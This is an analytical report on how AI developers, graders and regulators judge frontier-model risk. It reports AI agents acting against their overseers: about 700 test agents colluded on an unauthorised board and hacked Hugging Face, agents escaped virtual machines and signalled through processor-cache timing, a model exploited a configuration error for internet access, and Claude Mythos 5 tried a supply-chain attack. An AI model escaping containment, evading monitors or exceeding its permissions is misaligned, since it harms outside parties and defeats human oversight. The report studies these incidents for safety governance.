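Karnofsky replies that the company can't just change the policy at any time. He began pressing for the revision in February 2025, and it took a year. He wants people to judge each change on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is wrong. That is reasonable for a badly designed rule, but the people judging the merits now know what they will lose by keeping the rule.

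This is hard to judge from outside because each earlier amendment had a plausible reason, as did many of NASA's waivers. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped a fixed safety margin from its tests because it thought the science couldn't yet support a precise figure. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stronger security standard, it excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from that standard, on the grounds that such attacks mattered little to the dangers in question. Other amendments added new thresholds.

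Karnofsky is probably right that the old pledge would not have produced a long pause, but that doesn't justify letting the people a rule constrains decide when to loosen it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both approve releases and propose changes to the rules, and the board approves those changes after consulting the company's oversight trust. NASA's investigators wanted waivers to be decided by people with no responsibility for the schedule, and Anthropic could similarly let the trust veto any loosening.

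It could also announce a loosening a year before the change takes effect, so that the decision isn't tied to any particular model. The 2026 revision took a year anyway, so this needn't have delayed it much. A year's notice would be harder to accept if a rule was making things worse, so the trust might need the power to shorten the notice period.

Anthropic has other internal checks. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one recipient doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. At least 200 employees see the complete risk reports, so they can object if the public version is misleading. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance could see the complete reports. A third party also reviews the company about once a year, but it checks only whether the company followed procedure, so a report that is wrong about the risk could still pass.

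### When a developer can't rule out danger

Engineers at NASA had to prove that something was dangerous, but some AI developers have reversed the burden of proof and treat a model as dangerous unless they can show that it isn't. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of the model helping someone with biological weapons was low. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

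OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having reached its "High" threshold for biology. It had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026 it said it couldn't rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and on 1 September it classified the model as "Critical".

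The "cannot rule out" standard protects against some motivated reasoning, because weak evidence now leads to more caution. But nobody can rule out a danger completely, so a developer still has to decide how small a chance it will ignore. If it doesn't, it may adopt a cheap safeguard when the chance of danger is 1 per cent but an expensive one only when it is 40 per cent, without anyone having chosen either figure. The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 did almost nothing to set this threshold, because its most reassuring answer was "under 50 per cent".

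A simple decision rule gives the missing number. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *L* the loss the precaution would avoid if the harm were otherwise going to happen, and *C* the cost of the precaution. The developer should act when:

p × L > C, which is the same as p > C ÷ L

If a precaution would prevent a loss 50 times its cost, the trigger is a probability of 1 ÷ 50, or 2 per cent. If it would prevent only half of that loss, the ratio falls to 25 and the trigger rises to 4 per cent. A filter that costs a thousandth of the loss it would prevent is worth using at any probability above 0.1 per cent.

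The rule suggests that one threshold shouldn't trigger every precaution. A developer might add monitoring at 0.1 per cent, restrict access at 2 per cent and stop training at 20 per cent. This would answer part of Karnofsky's complaint, because staff could admit to a moderate risk without forcing the company to pause for several years.

A precaution that proves unnecessary may still have been the right decision. A developer who acts whenever the chance of harm is exactly 2 per cent will, on average, act needlessly 49 times out of 50. So the lack of strong evidence of danger nine months after Anthropic's decision in May 2025 doesn't show that the decision was wrong. But repeated false alarms can make colleagues stop listening, and *C* should include that harm.

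The calculation is reliable only if its three inputs are accurate, and a company has reasons to adjust all of them. The company pays for the precaution, while most of the loss would fall on other people. If it counted only a tenth of the loss in the first example, its trigger would rise from 2 to 20 per cent. For a catastrophe that could kill millions, people may not agree on a figure for the loss. The rule is therefore most useful when someone other than the release team sets the trigger before the tests begin.

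### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its AI agents could hack, some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The attack had caught OpenAI's officials unaware, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

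OpenAI's thresholds were a poor guide to this danger. Its April 2025 framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. But the agents did their damage during a test, about six weeks before OpenAI first designated a model as Critical for cyberattacks. Either the threshold was too high or the company was slow to recognise that a model had reached it.

OpenAI had also relied on isolated computing environments to contain its agents. In November it published its conclusion that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

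OpenAI first responded by pausing some of its training while it strengthened its systems. It announced the pause on 18 August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). The changes weren't enough to stop a research model from using a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October.

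OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access. The models practise browsing on a stored copy of web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. To test the new defences, the company had teams of agents try to break out. Some escaped from the virtual machines meant to separate them from the underlying computer. Others communicated by changing data in a processor's temporary memory and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI says it has fixed these faults.

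Finding such faults before an attacker does is useful, but fixing them doesn't show how many remain. Two teams searching separately could give a rough estimate. Suppose one finds ten faults, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team has found four of the first team's ten, or 40 per cent, so its eight faults are probably about 40 per cent of a total of 20. Together the teams have found 14, which leaves about six. The number remaining would probably be higher than that, because both teams tend to find the easy faults.

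OpenAI already has outsiders who could provide the second list. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. In October the reviewers said they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times, so the claim rests on the company's own judgement.

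OpenAI has also proposed writing safety cases for its models, and these could make its assumptions easier to challenge. If a safety case written before July had claimed that agents couldn't harm outsiders because they ran in isolation, a reviewer would have asked what would happen if the isolation failed. A safety case would help most if it also listed the observations that would make OpenAI withdraw it, and gave someone the authority to stop the work when they occurred.

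In late September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to the tasks and systems it was allowed to work on. Together with the pauses, this is good evidence that a developer will sometimes make a large sacrifice because of its own findings. Karnofsky had doubted that a policy like Anthropic's would lead any leading company to slow down significantly on its own. He may still be right, since OpenAI acted after its agents had attacked another company. In November, Anthropic likewise put off training its next model, nine months after it had dropped its pledge to pause.

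These decisions show that companies can be cautious without a binding rule, but outsiders can't predict when they will be. OpenAI hasn't published a test score that would have allowed GPT-6.1 Astra to go ahead. It has also said that it will restore internet access when better safeguards "justify" it but, as Engadget points out, hasn't said what those safeguards would have to achieve. It could set that condition now, while the attack is recent and no product depends on what it decides.

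### What outside grades measure

Several organisations grade developers' safety frameworks, which might offer an independent check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic did best with 34 per cent, Cohere worst with 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent, so many companies could improve a good deal by adopting their rivals' practices.

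Stelling and colleagues warn that these scores measure documents, so a company with careful practices and a vague framework would score too low, while one that wrote firm promises and broke them would score too high. As an example of a broken promise, they mention that xAI committed to sharing test results and then released its model Grok 4 without a model card. The scores also don't measure whether a promised process is any good. A company could earn credit for defining a capability threshold that was far too high to catch a dangerous model.

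Rankings can change a lot with the kind of evidence graders use. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other practices, gave Google DeepMind the same score but Meta only 5 per cent. Graders can also have conflicts of interest. SaferAI, the organisation behind the first set of scores, had helped the company G42 write the framework that came third. It disclosed this and published its reasons for every score so that readers could check them.

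The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring conduct. Seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered.

| Area | Main evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests that companies have carried out | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | Safety test scores, safeguards, incidents, military use | B− | C |
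| Safety frameworks | Published rules | B− | C+ |
| Existential safety | Strategy, research, internal controls | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | Company structure, protection for whistleblowers | B | C |
| Information sharing | Disclosures, public statements, policy positions | B+ | B− |

Even the grades for conduct rest largely on what companies choose to disclose, and the institute says it can't verify their claims. Its evidence runs only to 3 June, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then had the highest score for risk assessment, a C+. That grade isn't much of an endorsement, and one incident doesn't prove the ranking wrong, but a reader could not have told from it that OpenAI's test environments were unable to contain its agents.

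The two assessments also aren't fully independent, because the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. Agreement between them about a framework is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

Grading these documents is still useful because it makes it harder for a company to weaken a promise unnoticed. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. California can now fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little, and low grades for vague wording counter that incentive. But a company's wording can become weaker while its behaviour becomes more cautious. Stelling and colleagues' method marks down discretionary language, so Anthropic's framework would presumably lose credit for dropping the pledge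 to pause, even though the company delayed a model that same year.

A grader could measure conduct more directly by listing every promise that has a date or a visible result and counting how many the company kept. Anthropic's policy already requires each risk report to list the roadmap goals the company missed, so an outsider could start with that list and check whether it omits any missed goals.

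## How regulators respond to doubts about their own judgement

A law can take the final decision away from a company that keeps loosening its own rules and give it to officials, but they can also be wrong. They may misinterpret good evidence, reason well from evidence that the company selected, or understand the evidence but change their conclusion under political pressure. Each problem needs its own remedy. For example, training officials to interpret evidence won't help if they never see the important document.

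### Tests on officials

The World Bank tested a random sample of its own staff for its *World Development Report 2015*. In one experiment, everyone received the same table of numbers, but some were told it showed whether a skin cream cured a rash and others that it showed whether minimum wage laws reduced poverty. The raw counts were misleading, so staff had to compare proportions to get the right answer. About 65 per cent answered the skin cream question correctly, but only 45 per cent did so for minimum wage laws. Because the numbers were the same, the gap came from what staff already thought about the subject.

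Wording also affected staff's choices. When the Bank described a policy choice in terms of gains, 75 per cent of staff preferred the option with a certain outcome, compared with 34 per cent when it described the same choice in terms of losses.

*Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) reported similar experiments with staff from the Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. Their mistakes in reading the data tended to favour their existing political views. Discussion with colleagues seemed to reduce some of the biases, which is encouraging because officials seldom decide alone. But a group that shares a political view might discuss the evidence at length and still miss such mistakes.

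In 2018 the Behavioural Insights Team, which began as a unit of the UK Cabinet Office, published *Behavioural Government*. Hallsworth, Egan and colleagues described how bias can affect which problems governments notice, how they discuss them and how they carry out their plans. For example, officials may attend to whatever is in the news or overestimate how much control they will have over a policy. The team recommended methods such as premortems, in which officials imagine that a plan has failed and work out why. Much of the report's evidence came from existing research, so the report is more useful for identifying what can go wrong in government than for estimating how often it does.

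None of these people were deciding whether an AI model was safe. A direct test would be to give two groups of an AI regulator's staff the same technical file, except that one group's copy names a company with a good reputation and the other's names a company that has just had an accident. Any difference between the groups' risk estimates would come from the name.

### The reactor estimate that lost its regulator's support

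In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. Serious accidents were too rare to estimate their frequency from past cases, so the team calculated it from the rates of smaller failures. It used event trees, which start with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branch according to whether each safety system works. It also used fault trees, which estimate how often a system fails from how often its parts fail and its operators make mistakes. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, both will happen together about once in 100,000 years, provided the failures are independent.

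The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study* in October 1975. The study estimated that each reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of its core melting in a given year. Its summary compared the danger to the public with the danger from meteorites.

After criticism from scientists and Congress, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review its Reactor Safety Study. The group reported in 1978 that the study's method was sound and that regulators should use it more. It couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it found that the error bounds on them were "greatly understated". It also thought the study's summary described the study poorly and had encouraged people to misuse it.

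Understating uncertainty can matter even if the central estimate is right. The study generally treated its probabilities as accurate to within a factor of five either way. For the kind of skewed distribution it used, called lognormal, the average is higher than the median:

average = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2), where σ = ln(error factor) ÷ 1.645

The error factor is the ratio between the upper bound and the median. With a median of 1 in 20,000 and an error factor of 5, the average risk is about 1 in 12,400. If the true error factor were 30, the average would be about 1 in 2,400. A regulator who had planned for 1 in 12,400 would then face roughly five times that risk, even though the median was the same.

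In January 1979 the commission accepted the Lewis group's findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It kept the fault trees and event trees, which engineers could still use to find where a plant was weakest.

Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. At the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of at least one such accident in 500 reactor-years, very roughly the American total by then, would have been about 2.5 per cent. The accident was therefore evidence against the estimate, though a single event gives little information about how wrong it was.

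The commission gave the review to outsiders, published the result and changed its position before an accident forced it to. But the correction took more than three years and began with outside pressure. An AI regulator would have less time, because developers may replace a model several times in three years.

### How Boeing shaped the regulator's view of the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf, while the manufacturer continues to pay them. By 2016 it had delegated most of the certification work for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing.

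The MAX had a new system called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. In the first design, MCAS could move the horizontal tail by about 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later increased this to 2.5 degrees and let the system operate at low speeds. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020) that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers didn't.

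Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A 2020 investigation by the House of Representatives' transport committee found that Boeing had known since 2012 that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. Boeing had assumed pilots would react in about four. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the result but didn't tell the agency.

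Even with perfect reasoning, the FAA's engineers could have misjudged a system whose current design they hadn't seen. Suppose a company wrongly labels one critical change in five as routine. A regulator that examines every change labelled critical, but no others, will miss 20 per cent of the critical changes even if it makes no mistakes. Checking a random tenth of the changes labelled routine would reduce this only to 18 per cent, but would also show the regulator that the labels were unreliable.

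The FAA's dependence on Boeing only partly explains its mistakes with the 737 MAX. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA already had its own estimate of the danger, so its mistake was to accept too much risk and expect too much of the warning.

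In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA must examine new critical features, and the assumptions about pilots that they rely on, before delegating that work. It also approves each of the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and their managers may not interfere with them.

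The law kept delegation because the FAA still needs the manufacturers' expertise. Expert reviewers reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced, but not removed, the opportunities for managers to retaliate against the employees doing this delegated work. That January, a panel had blown out of another MAX in flight. The head of the FAA later told senators that the agency had been "too hands-off" and had relied too much on checking paperwork. The blowout resulted from a manufacturing failure, which a regulator can miss even when it demands better documents about a design, so it doesn't show that the certification reforms failed.

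### When politicians change the message

Political pressure can distort what officials tell the public even when their scientists have judged the evidence correctly. A week after the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the air around the World Trade Center site was safe to breathe. Its inspector general reported in 2003 that the agency didn't have enough data for such a broad claim, and that White House officials had persuaded it to add reassuring passages to its press releases and remove cautionary ones. Publishing the scientists' original assessment alongside the announcement would have let the public see the changes.

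The European Commission is under pressure from opposing sides as it begins to enforce its AI law. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that Donald Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google, and had warned that it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and campaign groups were urging the Commission to use its new powers firmly. This pressure doesn't show that either side has biased the Commission's decisions. To find out, one would have to compare its technical findings with the action it then took.

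US policy changed direction within four months. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine leading models before release. In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, he endorsed what he called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A government can reasonably prefer light regulation while accepting that the risk is high, so anyone checking its judgement should ask for its risk estimate separately from its policy.

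### A testing body that keeps revising its trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models and advises governments. It is a research body, not a regulator, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete with a given chance of success, based on how long the tasks take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. It published the estimate in December, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

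By February, AISI estimated internally that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both the 4.7-month and eight-month trends. The difference between these doubling times matters for planning. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time. After another year, that task length would rise to about 45 minutes if it doubled every eight months, or about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

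Both revisions were towards faster progress, which suggests that AISI had been underestimating the pace. But two revisions are weak evidence, and these weren't independent, since the estimates drew on many of the same models and tasks.

Progress may also really have accelerated, in which case each figure could have accurately described the past. Suppose task length doubled every ten months in one year and every five months in the next. It would have doubled 3.6 times in 24 months, or once every 6.7 months on average. That average would be correct, but it would underestimate the following year's progress if the faster pace continued. AISI warned that its fitted curve wasn't a prediction, so anyone who used it as one is partly responsible for the error.

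A better test of bias is whether officials could have predicted the direction of the revision. A forecaster who has used all her evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she expects to raise her estimate later, she should raise it now.

AISI's own method gave some reason to expect faster figures. To compare models over time, AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. The limit made all models look weaker, but newer models gain more from a larger allowance, so it probably made progress look slower too. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026) reported that when the firm Lyptus Research raised its limit from two million tokens to ten million, the length of tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 hours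 to 10.5 hours.

Lyptus put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months, between AISI's two figures. AISI's longest tasks are a weak basis for a trend, because only six would take a person eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them. When AISI left out any single model, its February estimate of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0, so it didn't depend on one unusual result.

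### Harder tests, solved at once

AISI then spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would have about doubled by the time the test was ready.

On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved the test the first time AISI used it. The news agency AFP's report in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), used the phrase "caught off guard" to describe the institute. AISI itself called the rate of progress since April "striking" and considered its results a minimum estimate of what the models could do.

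This result may not be a floor. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network also had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off some Windows protections for technical reasons. But an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, so the mistake evidently didn't make the test easy. More computing power or better tools might also have improved the results. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but warned that it didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

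AISI also had to reconsider the safety of its own testing. During a routine cyber evaluation, its agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, described new security measures on 1 October, and later that month published an investigation into why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain. Government testers had the same kind of containment failure as the companies they test. Disclosing it was a good response, though the account again came from the organisation responsible.

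### Who judges AI developers now

Regulators can reduce their dependence on developers only if they can obtain evidence themselves and act on it. Current arrangements differ in both respects. The table describes the two California bills as legislators considered them in 2025.

| Arrangement | Who judges | Whose evidence | What power it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office | The developer's documents and answers, the Commission's own tests, whistleblowers | Corrective orders, fines, exclusion from the EU market |
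| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Outside auditors | Largely the developer's records | The audit is compulsory |
| California's SB 813 | Private bodies approved by the attorney general | Largely the developer's records and tests | Certification, with some protection from lawsuits |
| California's AB 1405 | AI auditors who register with the state | Whatever the audit covers | A public register and a way to report auditors' misconduct |
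| White House accord | The company, an auditor it engages and a committee of its board | The company's systems and records | None in law |

The EU has the strongest powers of the five. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The Commission can interview a company's staff and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the Associated Press's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

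The AI Office sent its first formal questions in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). In one set, it asked developers about safety, security and outside evaluations. If the answers aren't sufficient, the Commission can test the model itself. By mid-October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* had described the incidents at AI companies as the AI Act's first real test.

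The Commission may not have enough people to use these powers fully. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 staff. If they divided their time equally among six large developers, each company would get six people, as many as METR alone has placed inside Anthropic. The AI Office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). The panel would be most useful as a check if its members recorded their views before hearing the Commission's.

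Illinois will require outside audits, but if they check only whether a company followed its own procedures, they could have the same gap as Anthropic's yearly outside review.

SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits, and so a strong reason to seek certification from the most lenient certifier. In Gujarat, pollution auditors who were chosen and paid by the companies they checked often under-reported emissions. A public register of auditors like the one in AB 1405 would make misconduct easier to trace, but it wouldn't remove the auditor's reason to please a client.

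The White House accord has four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't create a government auditor or specify a testing method. A company could satisfy it while choosing both the auditor and the questions the auditor examines. The signatories accepted that the measures might later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The government's Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, was due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days.

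### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. It was the first such lawsuit by a state, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he alleges, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

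No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. The company also said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The case could matter for regulators' judgement because a court can compel a company to produce evidence it wouldn't volunteer. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the allegation is accurate, the state has had much the same problem as the FAA, but a judge can now order disclosure.

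A lawsuit can also distort a judgement of risk. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable". Hindsight bias makes that easy to believe after an attack. OpenAI has the opposite incentive, to call the attack "unprecedented", because that makes it sound harder to prevent. The best evidence would be test results, warnings and messages from before July, read without knowing what happened next.

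The attorney general's office also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. That would be one test in 100 if there had been 8,000 tests, and one in 100,000 if there had been eight million. Either rate might justify action, because one escape can do serious harm, but a regulator needs to know the total number of tests to tell whether the problem is becoming more common.

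### When a vivid incident makes risk look too high

People tend to judge a danger as more likely when examples come easily to mind. A regulator who has just watched AI agents attack a company may therefore overestimate the risk of the next model.

Germany's response to the Fukushima accident in March 2011 may be an example. Within days, the government ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down, and eight never restarted commercial operation. The earthquake and tsunami revealed little about the condition of German plants, and Germany's reactor safety commission found them better protected against flooding and power loss than Fukushima had been. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) estimated that the replacement power caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly through air pollution from coal plants. But many Germans had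 opposed nuclear power for decades, so the decision didn't rest only on a mistaken estimate of risk.

A large reaction to one incident isn't always a mistake. How far an estimate should move depends on how much evidence supported the old one. A simple way to combine old and new evidence is:

new yearly rate = (earlier incidents + new incidents) ÷ (earlier years + new years)

Suppose officials expect one serious incident every ten years, and one happens in the next year. If their earlier evidence is equivalent to 20 years of observation with two incidents, their estimate of the annual rate rises from 10 per cent to 3 ÷ 21, or about 14 per cent. If it is equivalent to only two years with 0.2 incidents, the estimate rises to 1.2 ÷ 3, or 40 per cent. Evidence about AI agents is thin and the agents keep changing, so a large revision after the July attack could be reasonable. Applying the same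 revision to biological weapons would be less reasonable, because the attack revealed very little about them.

Many safeguards work better against underestimates of risk than overestimates. A whistleblower channel can uncover a danger that a company has hidden, but nobody is likely to use it to report that a model is safer than managers claim. Fines and lawsuits also mainly encourage caution. The 737 MAX reforms give the FAA more chances to find a fault but don't specify what should happen if the agency demands an unnecessary redesign.

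Independent testing can correct both underestimates and overestimates of risk if the tester publishes every result, including those in which a model does nothing dangerous. AISI, for example, reported both that the Astra models passed Zero Energy and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed it. Testing a random sample of models and tasks would also help, because a regulator who investigates only after accidents sees unusually bad cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended combining evidence of past harm with modelling, simulations and adversarial tests, and having third parties verify developers' safety claims. Such evidence can reveal a danger before anyone is harmed, or show that a frightening incident had a narrow cause.

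If AISI recorded a forecast before each new cyber test and its forecasts were repeatedly too low or too high, it could adjust later ones up or down using a rule like the UK Treasury's uplift. Officials can build a similar check into an emergency restriction by stating in advance what evidence would lead them to extend or end it. Otherwise, officials who imposed the restriction after a shock would have to admit a mistake to lift it.
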